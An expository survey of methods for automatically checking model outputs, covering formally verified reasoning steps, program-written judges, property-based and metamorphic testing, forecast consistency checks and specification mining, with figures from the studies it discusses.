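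Checking steps matters because a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning. In *Learning to Generate Formally Verifiable Step-by-Step Logic Reasoning via Structured Formal Intermediaries*, Chen, Zhou and Zhang (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on logic puzzles. For each step, the model wrote an explanation in English and a short record with the premises it used and the conclusion in formal notation. An answer received a reward of 1 if it was correct and every step passed, 0.3 if it was correct but a step failed, and 0.1 if it was wrong but in the right format.

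On the hard puzzles, a model trained only on final answers was right 91.3 per cent of the time, but only 22.0 per cent of its responses combined a right answer with reasoning that an LLM judge considered sound. With the step checks, these figures were 93.0 and 76.1 per cent. Chen, Zhou and Zhang warn that the formal records may omit part of the English reasoning, so a response can pass every check and still contain an unsound argument.

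The short records were important for a model of this size. When the researchers asked it to write complete proofs in Lean, a programming language for formal proofs, only 13.8 per cent of its responses to the hard puzzles earned the full reward. Many of the proofs that ran used a single generic command that had little to do with the accompanying explanation.

Zhang, Mao and colleagues tightened the method by letting a later step build only on conclusions that have already passed, and by giving credit for a right answer only to the steps it depends on. When they removed the formal checks from the training of Qwen3-8B, the share of steps that passed on hard puzzles fell from 90.2 to 57.7 per cent, while accuracy fell only from 92.6 to 90.3 per cent. A check on final answers would have missed most of that difference. However, the pass rate is not independent evidence of good reasoning, since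 the full method trains on the same kind of check.

In both studies, the puzzles came with their premises in formal logic. For an ordinary argument, a person or a model has to translate the text into logic first, and a bad translation can make a valid step fail the check. *Verifying Human-Written Reasoning References* (2026) applies solver checks to arguments that people wrote for FOLIO, a set of logic puzzles with formal versions. It does not automatically count a failed check as a human error, because earlier work had found mistakes in FOLIO's own formal statements.

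A rubric can also combine a solver check with softer criteria. *Rubric as Reward* describes a rubric with five criteria. Programs check the answer, the validity of the steps and the format, while the use of the premises and the completeness of the reasoning require judgement. Training a three-billion-parameter model with separate rewards for the program-checked criteria gave the best accuracy, 51.8 per cent on 166 hard puzzles. The gain over the baseline was 6.6 points, or about 11 puzzles, so its size is uncertain. Training also improved performance on the program-checked criteria but worsened it on the soft ones, much as code-only rewards did in the experiment by Peng and colleagues.

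### Programs in place of the judge

The methods above use a language model to judge the soft criteria. PAJAMA (Program-As-a-Judge Automated Model Assessment) uses programs for these too. A language model writes the programs once, and they can then score any number of answers without further calls to a model. In the first version, described in *Time To Impeach LLM-as-a-Judge* (Huang, Vishwakarma and Sala, 2025), GPT-4o wrote 52 programs from six criteria. On one dataset, the accuracy of the programs' combined verdict rose from about 59 per cent with three programs to 82.2 per cent with all 52.

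In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) enlarged the system. They wrote ten rubrics, covering relevance, language quality, completeness, signs of factual accuracy, logical coherence, concision, visible reasoning, suitable expressions of uncertainty, formatting and specific evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 80 programs for each of five datasets. Each prompt contained one rubric and ten pairs of answers with the preferred one marked. A filter removed programs that closely resembled earlier ones.

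Each program takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Because the programs use different scales, the system converts their scores to a range from 0 to 1 before comparing the two answers in a pair. A program votes for the higher-scoring answer if the gap exceeds a threshold and otherwise abstains. With scores of 0.62 and 0.55, the gap is 0.07, so a program with a threshold of 0.05 votes for the first answer and one with a threshold of 0.10 abstains. Huang and colleagues chose each threshold using up to 500 labelled pairs. They then dropped every program that was right less than half the time and kept the best of the others, between 8 and 21 per dataset.

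The system weights the remaining votes by estimating each program's accuracy from how often the programs agree. The simplest version of this idea assumes that three programs make independent errors. Convert each accuracy *p* into *a* = 2*p* − 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect accuracy gives 1. For any two programs, the share of pairs on which they agree minus the share on which they disagree equals the product of their *a* values. Suppose that programs 1 and 2 agree on 62 per cent of pairs, 1 and 3 on 56 per cent, and 2 and 3 on 54 per cent. The differences are 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, which gives

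*a*₁ = √(0.24 × 0.12 ÷ 0.08) = 0.6

Program 1 is therefore right 80 per cent of the time, a figure calculated without using any correct answers. The calculation assumes that the programs' errors are independent. If several programs reward length, they will agree on long, bad answers, and the calculation will overestimate their accuracy. Selecting programs on labelled pairs reduces this risk, unless the labels also favour long answers.

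When the programs disagree or their combined verdict is close to even, the system can pass the pair to an LLM judge. The results below are for the programs alone, with two of the LLM judges for comparison.

| Dataset | Source of the correct labels | Programs (%) | GPT-5 Thinking (%) | Qwen2.5-14B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLM | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 95.1 | 98.0 |
| Prometheus | GPT-4 | 88.8 | 96.4 | 98.6 |
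| PandaLM | People | 70.4 | 82.6 | 81.9 |
| MultiPref | Majority of four people | 72.2 | 68.4 | 74.9 |
| Preference-700K | People and language models | 67.8 | 72.1 | 72.1 |
| All pairs | | 78.1 | 85.7 | 87.8 |

The programs scored almost 10 points below the best judge, Qwen2.5-14B, an open model much smaller than the proprietary ones. Huang and colleagues describe the programs as within 8 points of GPT-5 Thinking, which they call the strongest proprietary judge, but GPT-4.1 scored higher, at 87.7 per cent. The programs were much faster, judging about 439 pairs per second, compared with 8.8 for Qwen2.5-14B and 0.1 for GPT-5 Thinking.

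Whether escalation improves accuracy depends on how strong the judge is. With OLMo-3-7B as the judge, escalating 42 per cent of the pairs gave 82.2 per cent accuracy, slightly better than the 81.6 per cent the judge achieved alone, at more than twice the speed. With Qwen2.5-14B, the same arrangement also more than doubled the speed, but accuracy fell from 87.7 to 84.8 per cent because weaker programs decided the cases that looked easy.

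### Training a reward model on the programs' verdicts

Huang and colleagues also used the programs to label training data for a reward model, a model that learns to score answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 20,000 pairs from Prometheus, once with the programs' labels and once with GPT-4's, and did the same with JudgeLM. Writing the programs cost about $7 per dataset, while GPT-4's labels cost about $364 for Prometheus and $296 for JudgeLM. On RewardBench, a separate test in which a reward model picks the better of two answers, the models trained on the programs' labels had higher average scores, 55.8 against 52.2 per cent for Prometheus and 61.6 against 57.5 per cent for JudgeLM.

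These averages are less impressive than they sound, because guessing would score 50. On data from the same source as the training pairs, models trained on GPT-4's labels beat those trained on the programs' labels by 5 points on Prometheus and 7 on JudgeLM. After training on Prometheus, the model with the programs' labels also did worse on RewardBench's Chat Hard category, scoring 30.0 per cent against 38.8 for the model with GPT-4's labels, both well below chance. On one part of that category, which contains answers designed to mislead a judge, the model with the programs' labels was right only 15 per cent of the time.

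The pattern was different in the earlier study, where a smaller model trained on GPT-4's labels for Prometheus scored 91.9 per cent on RewardBench's Chat category and 82.3 on Reasoning. Those scores are far above the 75.0 and 59.5 that Huang and colleagues obtained with the programs' labels, though the programs' labels did slightly better on Chat Hard. In the 2026 study, the model trained on GPT-4's labels scored only 68.4 on Chat and 55.7 on Reasoning. The two studies used different models, and the earlier one had about three times as many training pairs, but the low 2026 scores suggest that the programs' labels may have beaten an unusually weak baseline.

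### What the programs measure

The accuracy figures measure how often the programs' combined vote picks the answer that people or GPT-4 preferred, not whether each program measures what its rubric describes. A program named after the logical coherence rubric could improve the vote's accuracy by favouring long answers with many linking words, if the preference labels favour them too. Testing whether it measures coherence would require labelling answers for coherence and comparing those labels with the program's output.

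The code gives reason for doubt. The instructions for writing the programs allow ordinary text and number operations but no heavy language-processing tools, so the programs rely mostly on surface features. The sample program for logical coherence compares the words used in different parts of the answer, rewards staying on topic and subtracts points for signs of contradiction or a cut-off ending. Consider the argument "All cats are mammals. Rex is a mammal. So Rex is a cat." It repeats its key words, stays on topic and contradicts nothing, so a program of this kind would probably not mark it down, although a solver would reject the last step. The rubric for factual accuracy rewards specific names, dates and numbers, but a program that cannot look up facts cannot distinguish an invented date from a real one.

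When Huang and colleagues left the rubrics out of the prompts, the programs became repetitive, and accuracy fell on four of the five datasets, from 81.1 to 66.6 per cent on JudgeLM. The rubrics therefore made the programs more varied, but variety would help the combined vote even if no program measured its own rubric well.

The bias tests also show how much the programs depend on surface features. Huang and colleagues took pairs of equally good answers, altered one answer in a way that should not matter, and counted how often the verdict changed. The programs changed their verdict in 12.1 per cent of cases on average, less than any of the nine open LLM judges, the best of which averaged 13.7 per cent. These averages include a test that swaps the order of the answers. The programs score each answer separately, so swapping the order cannot change their verdict, but it changed the judges' verdicts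 in 40 to 94 per cent of cases. Without this test, the programs average 15.1 per cent, and six of the nine judges change their verdict less often than the programs do.

Decorative formatting, such as headings, bullet points and emojis, changed the programs' verdict in 23.1 per cent of cases, a higher rate than for any of the judges. Gendered wording changed it in 7.7 per cent, a higher rate than for all but one judge. Invented references changed it in 20.3 per cent. The programs did better with padding, at 9.3 per cent, because many of them penalise answers that are too long.

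Huang and colleagues reply that code can be read and repaired. Some of the programs gave bonus points for numbered lists, bullet points and headings ending in a colon. Anyone who read the code could find the lines responsible, whereas an LLM judge with the same preference has no such lines to delete. The researchers gave a coding agent, Claude Code, a list of biases to remove from the programs. After the revision, the share of cases in which formatting changed the verdict fell from 23.1 to 13.7 per cent, and the average over all the tests fell from 12.1 to 7.6 per cent.

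The repair was incomplete, though. The decorated answer now won 53.3 per cent of the time, up from 48.9, even though the formatting changed fewer verdicts. The agent also knew which biases the test would cover, so the results provide little evidence about flaws that nobody has noticed yet. Because the answers in each pair were equally good, the test cannot show whether the edited programs still recognise a better answer.

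Repairing a check also requires that the right rule can be written as code. Deleting a bonus for bullet points is easy. But to reject the argument about Rex, the coherence program would need a way to identify the claims in the sentences, which in practice means adding a language model or translating the argument for a solver.

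## What can be tested when nobody knows the right answer?

Many of the checks described so far compare an answer with something already known, such as a correct result or a reference text. Software testers often have no known answer to compare with, because working out the correct output for thousands of inputs is slow or impossible. They can instead test a property, a statement that must hold for every valid input. For example, a tester can check a program's square root of 7,391 without knowing the correct root, by multiplying the answer by itself and seeing whether the result is 7,391, allowing for rounding.

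A property-based test automates this. A generator produces valid inputs, often at random, and the program runs on each one. An oracle, the procedure that decides pass or fail, then checks each result against the property. Hypothesis, a Python library for property-based testing, tries 100 inputs by default. When an input fails, Hypothesis searches for a simpler one that still fails, a process called shrinking.

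*A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a test that only checks whether a sorting program's output is in order. A program that loses items can pass this test, and one that always returns an empty list passes every time. The table shows which other properties would expose a bad output for the input [3, 1, 3].

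| Output | In order | Same length | Same set of values | Same count of each value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ ] | yes | no | no | no |
| [0, 0, 0] | yes | yes | no | no |
| [1, 3] | yes | no | yes | no |
| [1, 1, 3] | yes | yes | yes | no |
| [1, 3, 3] | yes | yes | yes | yes |

Only comparing how often each value appears in the input and the output shows that [1, 1, 3] is wrong. For any list of whole numbers, exactly one output is in order and has the same counts as the input. These two properties therefore define sorting completely, but few tasks have such a complete set.

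Shrinking makes a failure easier to understand by simplifying the input that caused it. Suppose a program drops repeated values and the generator draws [12, −4, 7, 12, 30]. The library removes items and reduces numbers as long as the test keeps failing, and might end with [0, 0], which makes the fault obvious.

### How well language models write property tests

The hard part of writing such a test is finding a property that the program is supposed to have. *Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (Vikram and Sunshine, 2023) found that GPT-4, the best model tested, wrote correct tests for 21 per cent of the properties stated in software documentation.

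Later systems could run their tests and revise them. In *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025) built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that read Python code and its documentation, proposed properties, tested them and reported the failures it considered real bugs. It produced 984 reports on 933 modules from 100 packages. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 reports, sampled from the 80 per cent that a language model had scored highest. They judged 56 per cent valid and 32 per cent both valid and worth sending to the developers. Their initial agreement was low (kappa 0.31), since judging a report takes knowledge of the package. A stricter ranking picked out 21 reports, of which 18 were valid. If 56 per cent of all the reports are valid, the agent cost about $10 per valid bug.

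One property was that random numbers drawn from the Wald distribution are never negative. NumPy, a widely used numerical library, sometimes returned negative ones because of rounding error, and its developers accepted a fix. Another property was that Easter falls on a Sunday. A date library returned other weekdays when set to the Julian calendar, but its maintainers replied that this was intended, because the calendar systems differ. The test was therefore a false reject, because it checked for a property that sounded obvious but that the function was never meant to guarantee.

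Naziri and colleagues ran the same agent with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs: two deep learning libraries, two databases, two system tools, two compilers and two engines that serve language models. They sent 180 bug reports to the developers, who confirmed 109 and rejected 3. The other 68 were still pending. Of the confirmed bugs, 44 duplicated reports made after the model's training data ended. The other 65 were new, and developers had fixed 23 of them.

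Only 24 of the 180 reports were about crashes, uncaught errors or programs that hung. The rest were about wrong results, which a tester can recognise only by knowing what the program should do. For instance, replacing text inside an empty string should give an empty string, but the database ArangoDB returned null. The test found this by comparing the result with that of Python's replacement function.

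When the researchers examined 30 raw test failures from an earlier stage, only 9 were real violations. The low rejection rate does not show that the agent's tests are usually right when they fail, because the researchers filtered the failures before reporting any. They had an AI agent discard false alarms, then read and reproduced the remaining bugs themselves.

Property-based tests also miss bugs that ordinary example-based tests catch. In *Understanding the Characteristics of LLM-Generated Property-Based Tests in Exploring Edge Cases*, Tanaka, Tanaka and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4 write both kinds of test for 16 faulty programs. Each kind exposed 11 of the faults, and together they exposed 13.

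### Properties as feedback for writing code

A model that writes both a program and the expected outputs for its tests may make the same mistake in both. *Effective LLM Code Refinement via Property-Oriented and Structurally Minimal Feedback* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2025) argues that testing for properties of the output reduces this risk, because checking a solution is often easier than producing one. On 100 programming problems, the open model DeepSeek-R1-32B wrote correct solutions for 63 per cent, while its verification was accurate for 87 per cent. On the hard problems, the figures were 32 and 76 per cent.

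In their system, one model writes a program and another proposes five properties the output should have and turns them into code. The system discards any property that contradicts the problem's published examples, then runs the program on 64 generated inputs. If the program fails on any of them, the first model receives the shortest failing input, the wrong output and the property it violates. For a program that breaks numbers into prime factors, the message might be that the factors multiply to 2 when they should multiply to 4. The first model can try up to five times to repair the program.

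DeepSeek-R1-32B went from solving 64.4 per cent of the problems on the LiveCodeBench benchmark to solving 76.5 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent for the best competing method. The wording of the feedback contributed to the gain. In a separate test on hard problems, a single repair attempt raised the success rate from 28.1 to 32.0 per cent when the model saw the expected output, and to 36.2 per cent when it saw the same failure described as a broken property.

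He and colleagues also measured how many faulty programs the properties exposed. Before they added the property checks, 25.3 per cent of programs ran normally but gave a wrong answer. With the checks, some of these programs failed a property, and the share fell to 12.6 per cent. About half of these wrong programs therefore satisfied every property on every input tried.

### From a description to a property

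In these studies, a model derived the properties from code, documentation or a problem statement. *From Natural Language to Executable Properties for Property-based Testing of Mobile Apps* (Xiong, Su and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from a person's description of what an app should do. For a file manager, the description might be that if the screen shows a list of items and a search button, and the user taps an item whose name has no dot, then the path shown afterwards must contain that name. A language model translates this into code. The testing tool then generates taps and other actions and checks whether the app satisfies the property.

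GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 each translated 118 of 124 descriptions (95.2 per cent) into correct code. Code counted as correct only if it reproduced a known bug and matched the conditions and steps of a human-written property, because code that omits a condition may still catch the bug. All six failures involved the wrong button or text field. App developers often give these elements uninformative names, so the system first has a model explain what each one does. Without those explanations, GPT-4o's accuracy fell to 75.0 per cent. Its accuracy on 1,180 paraphrases of the original descriptions was 87.6 per cent.

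Ten graduate students in software engineering tried both approaches. They averaged 273 seconds to write a description and 626 to write the code by hand. The descriptions led to 29 correct properties out of 30, and the handwritten code led to 26. Most of the handwritten errors came from unfamiliarity with the testing tool, so experienced users might gain less from writing descriptions.

These results measure translation more than interpretation, because one of the researchers wrote the 124 descriptions from existing code, so they already spelled out each step. A faithful translation also keeps any flaw in the description. For example, "a name with no dot" is meant to identify a folder, but a file called README has no dot either, so the property would wrongly require it to open like a folder.

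### Comparing two answers to related inputs

Free text rarely has a property as definite as sorted order, but a tester can often say how a change in the input should affect the output. Testing against that expectation is called metamorphic testing, which *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) describes as checking relations among several runs of a program instead of comparing each output with a known answer.

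Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, brought the idea to language software with CheckList, a tool unrelated to the yes-or-no checklists discussed earlier. Two of its test types could be run on tweets that nobody had labelled as positive or negative. An invariance test makes a change that should not affect the result, such as replacing "Cuba" with "Canada" in a tweet to an airline. In late 2019, Google's commercial sentiment analyser failed 20.8 per cent of the tests that swapped place names. A directional test makes a change that should shift the result in only one direction, if at all. Adding "You are lame." to a tweet, for example, should not make its sentiment more positive. Yet Google's score rose by more than 0.1 in 34.6 per cent of the tests that added a negative phrase, while Microsoft's did so in 0.8 per cent.

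The same method can test a check on a soft criterion such as readability. For a reader who doesn't know what a ledger is, removing the definition should not make a text easier to read. But the Flesch–Kincaid formula gives "A ledger, a shared record book, lists each sale" a grade of 2.3 and "A ledger lists each sale" a grade of 0.5, which means it rates the version without the definition as easier. The formula therefore fails this directional test, and no human ratings are needed to show it. Huang and colleagues used invariance tests to check their judging programs for bias.

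Language models fail many such tests, though not every failure is an error. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026) describes a study that ran about 560,000 tests of 36 relations on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Hermes 2. The failure rate averaged 18 per cent and reached 80 per cent for some relations. The original paper, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025), reports a high rate of false alarms. For example, one relation requires software to replace the keywords in a text with unrelated terms, and the software can misjudge which words are key and which terms are unrelated. In question answering, 31 per cent of the false alarms came from the limits of the similarity measure used to compare answers. Sorting avoids these problems because a program can determine exactly whether two numbers are equal, which it can't do for the meanings of two sentences.

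### Contradictions in judgements that people cannot mark

*Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) applies this approach where people cannot grade the answers, either because the model is better than they are or because the outcome hasn't happened yet. If the true answers to several questions must satisfy some relation and the model's answers do not, at least one of the model's answers is wrong.

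Researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a program that plays better than any human. In positions without pawns or castling, rotating or mirroring the board cannot change who is winning. The program's evaluation, on a scale from −1 (a loss) to 1 (a win), changed by more than 0.25 in 0.6 per cent of 200,000 such positions. In another test, GPT-3.5 Turbo decided whether to grant bail. In 78 of 1,560 cases, it denied bail but changed that decision when the researchers made the defendant's criminal record worse. Those decisions are inconsistent whether or not the defendant deserved bail.

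Forecasts allow a more exact test. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.70 that a bill will pass by June and, when asked separately, 0.45 that it will not. Exactly one of these must happen, so the probabilities should add up to 1, but they add up to 1.15. If the forecaster treats them as fair prices, someone can sell it two tickets, one for $0.70 that pays $1 if the bill passes by June and one for $0.45 that pays $1 if it doesn't. The seller collects $1.15, pays out $1 and keeps $0.15 whatever happens. We therefore know before June that at least one of the probabilities is wrong, but not which.

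Whether this pair counts as a failure depends on the threshold. Fluri and colleagues measure the gap, here 0.15, and call it a strong violation above 0.2. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, instead calculate the profit that a trader could guarantee under a standard set of market rules. For forecasts *p* and *q* of an event and its negation, this is

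*V* = −2 ln(√(*p*(1 − *q*)) + √((1 − *p*)*q*))

With 0.70 and 0.45, *V* is about 0.024, well above their threshold of 0.01. The same gap gives a larger *V* near 0 and 1, where a small difference in probability can matter a lot.

In 2023, GPT-4 had a gap of more than 0.2 on 10.9 per cent of such pairs, compared with 52.6 per cent for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The problem persists in newer models. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) tested a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with access to news searches. Its average squared gap was 0.047, about twice the 0.0225 in the example above.

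The result also depends on how the tester obtains the probabilities. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) treats asking the questions in one chat as a weaker test than asking them in separate chats, where the model cannot adjust one answer to fit another. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the open model Qwen3.8-27B had a negation error of 0.293 when the researchers calculated its forecast from the probabilities of its first output token, and 0.122 when the model stated its forecast as a number.

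### Consistent and still wrong

Consistency is necessary for correct probabilities but not sufficient. A forecaster that gives a bill a 0.99 chance of passing and a 0.01 chance of failing is consistent, but badly wrong if the bill fails. Paleka and colleagues point out that a forecaster could answer 0.5 to every question and pass three of their ten checks, including the one for negation.

They also measured how closely inconsistency tracked accuracy across a range of forecasters. They scored accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Inconsistency on a conditional probability check, which tests whether P(A) × P(B given A) equals P(A and B), correlated strongly with the Brier score, at 0.92 and 0.71 on two sets of questions. For the negation check, the correlations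 were 0.60 and −0.36. Some of this relationship arises because stronger models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate.

Making a forecaster more consistent does not reliably make it more accurate. The forecasts of 0.70 that the bill will pass and 0.45 that it won't become consistent if each falls by 0.075, to 0.625 and 0.375. This lowers their combined squared error by 0.011 whether or not the bill passes. But if it does pass, the squared error of the first forecast rises from 0.09 to 0.14. Paleka and colleagues automated a similar repair for GPT-4o mini. It improved consistency on the checks they targeted, but did not reliably improve accuracy or consistency on other checks.

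Yuan and colleagues compared several ways to repair contradictory forecasts on 1,587 questions. When they gave GPT-5.1 its related forecasts and told it to reconcile them, it removed every contradiction, but its Brier score became 4.0 per cent worse. Making the smallest numerical changes that removed the contradictions improved the score by 2.8 per cent. The best results came from training a smaller model on past outcomes, with a penalty for inconsistency, and giving it the reasoning behind each forecast. This improved the Brier score by 9.3 per cent and cut contradictions by 82 to 90 per cent, depending on their type.

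The gain in forecast accuracy did not come from the penalty for inconsistency. When Yuan and colleagues removed it from the training, the Brier score improved by 9.7 per cent, though that difference could be due to chance. Violations of the rule that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 1 still fell by 52 per cent. *Revealed Rationality* (2026) cites a similar result from 2025, in which reinforcement learning on forecast outcomes reduced contradictions that the training had not targeted.

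## Where do checks come from when nobody has written the criteria down?

A tester can check a property only after someone has stated it, and people leave many requirements unstated. Specification mining infers requirements from other evidence, such as records of what a program did, comments in its code, or people's choices between answers.

### Rules from recorded behaviour

Ammons, Bodík and Larus named the method in *Mining Specifications* (2002). They recorded the calls that working programs made to a library and summarised the frequent patterns as a state machine showing which calls may follow which. They reasoned that programs in regular use are mostly correct, so their common behaviour is some evidence of the rules they should obey. Daikon, a tool that Michael Ernst and colleagues developed around the same time, looks for rules about values. It starts with many candidate rules, such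 as "x is never negative" or "x is at most y", and discards each one that a recorded run contradicts. It reports the rest as likely invariants, meaning rules that may hold on every run.

Suppose a shop has an unwritten policy of giving a full refund within 30 days and nothing afterwards, and its software has recorded four returns:

| Price | Days since purchase | Refund |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3 | 20 |
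| 35 | 10 | 35 |
| 50 | 40 | 0 |
| 80 | 45 | 0 |

All four returns fit the rule that nobody gets a refund after 30 days. They also fit the rule that items priced at 50 or more get no refund, because the two expensive items happened to come back late. A fifth return, of an item priced at 50 that comes back after 5 days and is refunded 50, would eliminate the false rule about price. Daikon suppresses rules that could easily hold by chance, but this does not correct for unrepresentative runs. More runs would not expose a fault that is always present. If the shop means to refund the delivery charge but its software never does, every recorded return will fit the rule that delivery charges are not refunded.

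In *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023) found a real example of this in a Java mathematics library. Daikon proposed a postcondition, a statement written as code that must be true when a function finishes. It required the function's result to be close to 1.0 or 1.5, apparently because the existing tests produced only those two values. The corrected function can return many other positive numbers.

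The researchers tried Daikon on 101 historical bugs, including the one in that function. It proposed postconditions for 78 of them, but in only three cases did a postcondition separate the faulty code from the repaired code, and two of those three did so only by chance, because of the particular tests used. The comparison put Daikon at a disadvantage because it learned from the faulty code, and so could adopt the fault as a rule, and because the researchers had selected bugs that one of two rival methods had caught.

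### From a comment to an assertion

A comment above a function often describes what the programmer wanted, which may differ from what the code does. Endres and colleagues asked language models to translate such comments into postconditions, a task they call nl2postcond, and scored the results on correctness and completeness. A postcondition is correct if it holds in every test of a working reference program. Its completeness is the share of wrong programs it catches by being false in at least one test. An incorrect postcondition can cause false rejects, and an incomplete one can cause false accepts. A useful check needs both properties, since the assertion "true" is always correct but catches no wrong programs.

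The tests came from EvalPlus, a set of 164 Python problems with about 775 tests each. To get wrong programs, the researchers had GPT-3.5 attempt each problem 200 times and then write 200 more solutions with deliberate mistakes. They kept the solutions that failed the tests in different ways, a median of 55 per problem.

One of their examples is a function that removes numbers with duplicates from a list. Suppose its comment reads, "Remove numbers that occur more than once and keep the rest in order." For the input [1, 2, 3, 2, 4], the programmer wants [1, 3, 4]. Three wrong programs return [1, 2, 3, 4], an empty list and [4, 3, 1]. The table shows which of these outputs pass each of four possible assertions.

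| Assertion | Accepts [1, 3, 4] | Catches [1, 2, 3, 4] | Catches [ ] | Catches [4, 3, 1] |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The result is a list | yes | no | no | no |
| The result has as many different values as the input | no | no | yes | yes |
| Every number in the result occurs exactly once in the input | yes | yes | no | no |
| The result contains exactly the numbers that occur once, in their original order | yes | yes | yes | yes |

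The assertion that the result is a list checks almost nothing, because any program that returns a list passes. The assertion that the result has as many different values as the input is too strict. It would be right only if the function kept one copy of each duplicate, so it rejects the correct answer. GPT-4 wrote that assertion and the one about numbers occurring exactly once. Endres and colleagues count the latter as correct, but an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list contains no number that could break the rule. Only the last assertion is adequate, and it is nearly a second version of the function.

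GPT-4 was the best of the three models tested, all from 2023. When the prompt asked for a postcondition covering the function's whole behaviour, 63 per cent of its attempts were correct, and the correct ones caught 85 per cent of the wrong programs on average. When the prompt asked for only one aspect of the behaviour, 77 per cent were correct, but the correct ones caught only 52 per cent. The paper's two headline figures come from different prompts, so no single set-up achieved both. One is a correct postcondition for up to 96 per cent of problems, given ten attempts, and the other is up to 81 per cent of wrong programs caught.

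Many of the correct postconditions were almost trivial. The researchers labelled 900 of GPT-4's postconditions from the one-aspect prompt and found that 47 per cent included a check on the result's type, such as whether it was a whole number. Postconditions with type checks caught on average 14 per cent of the wrong programs that GPT-3.5 had written by accident, compared with 82 per cent for those requiring part of the result to equal a calculated value.

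Performance was much lower on real software. The postconditions from two models and two prompts together caught 64 of 525 historical bugs in Java projects, or 12 per cent.

### Inputs, earlier values and repeated attempts

A postcondition can be right for every input the programmer had in mind and still cause false alarms. In *Beyond Postconditions*, Richter and Wehrheim (2025) give the example of a function that finds the largest prime factor of a number, which the programmer assumed would be greater than 1 and not prime. A postcondition generated for this function passed all the tests, but a verifier, which searches for inputs that break a rule, reported a bug for the input 1, which the function was never meant to handle. Their method, NL2Contract, therefore also asks the model for preconditions, which state the inputs a function is meant to accept.

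With postconditions alone, 86.6 per cent of GPT-5's first attempts passed the tests, but only 13.0 per cent were sound, meaning that they admitted no invalid inputs and the verifier found no violation by the reference program within a minute. With preconditions as well, 89.0 per cent passed and 81.1 per cent were sound. Most of the gap in soundness arose because the older prompt never asked for preconditions. When both methods were given the right preconditions, the new prompt's advantage shrank to about 10 points. Preconditions also helped the verifier find bugs. Of 31 real bugs in solutions to introductory programming tasks, it found 3 with only postconditions, 14 with GPT-5's full contracts and 19 with contracts written by people.

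Some requirements describe a change, which a program can check only if it has saved the earlier state. *SpecProbe* (Zhang, Wang and Zhai, first posted in 2025, revised in 2026) gives the example of a function that should "consume a quoted string", so its position in the text must move forward. An nl2postcond-style assertion meant to check this used the position after the call on both sides of the comparison. *SpecProbe*'s format lets the model save values before the call, so the check can compare the old position with the new one.

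A small model trained for this format caught 80 of 726 Java bugs, while GPT-5.5, a much larger model from 2026, caught 233 using the same format. The researchers gave the models the functions that developers later repaired, so these figures do not measure whether a model could find the bug.

Over-strict checks remained common. Of the small model's failed postconditions, 46 per cent ran properly but were stricter than the function's guarantee. In a sample of these, 73 per cent required an exact value where only a looser relation had to hold. Vacuous checks were rarer, making up about 5 per cent of the postconditions that agreed with the code.

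The small model caught none of the 39 bugs involving input and output streams. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to requirements missing from the documentation, such as that encoding an empty input should produce an empty output. A comment can supply only the criteria its author mentioned, directly or indirectly.

*SPECMIND* (Le, Pham and colleagues, 2026) lets the model revise its postconditions. The model proposes an assertion, gets feedback on whether it passes the tests and catches the wrong programs, and tries again. One function in the study returns −1 if no number in a list meets a condition. Early attempts took the form "the result is −1 or...", which a program that always returns −1 would satisfy. On the fifth attempt, the model dropped that form and wrote an assertion that was correct and complete.

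With feedback and up to 12 attempts, Llama 4 Scout produced correct postconditions for 99.4 per cent of the EvalPlus problems tested and caught 89.6 per cent of the wrong programs. A single nl2postcond attempt by the same model produced correct postconditions for 73.3 per cent and caught 36.0 per cent. Up to 12 independent attempts without feedback raised those figures to 84.9 and 52.6 per cent, so the feedback contributed more than the extra attempts. However, the feedback appears to come from the same tests and wrong programs as the final score, so the result is a weak guide to performance on new faults.

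SpecMind also gives the model the function's code and defines correctness as agreement with it. This is safe on EvalPlus because the reference programs are correct. Ordinary software raises the same problem as Daikon, since a postcondition that agrees with faulty code specifies the fault as correct behavior.

### Criteria from people's choices

An essay or a piece of advice may come with no code or comments to draw criteria from, but there is often a record of which of two answers someone preferred. In *OpenRubrics* (2025), Liu, Xu and colleagues show a language model a request, the preferred answer and the rejected one, and ask for criteria that explain the difference. In one example, the request is to make the sentence "I was delighted to hear from you" negative. The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you", and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." The model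 produces one hard rule, that the sentence must be in its negative form, and two broader principles, that the answer should preserve the meaning while negating it and that it should keep the grammatical structure.

The model then judges the pair again using its own rubric, and Liu and colleagues discard the rubric if the model picks the wrong answer. A later method, *CDRRM* (2026), applies a similar filter. The filter is weak because each request has only one pair. A judge that guessed would let half the useless rubrics through, and a judge that would have chosen the preferred answer without the rubric would let through more.

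Liu and colleagues used the surviving rubrics to train two copies of Qwen3-8B, one to write a rubric from the request alone and the other to judge answers with that rubric. On benchmarks that test whether a judge picks the better answer, the trained pair averaged 70.1 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for the untrained model doing both jobs. On HelpSteer3, a collection of human preferences, the trained pair scored 67.0 per cent and the untrained model 60.8 per cent. Because the training changed the judge as well as the rubric writer, these gains do not show how much the recovered criteria contributed.

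For the scientific and medical requests, the labels came from other reward models' rankings of the answers rather than from human choices, so the rubrics partly describe what those models score highly.

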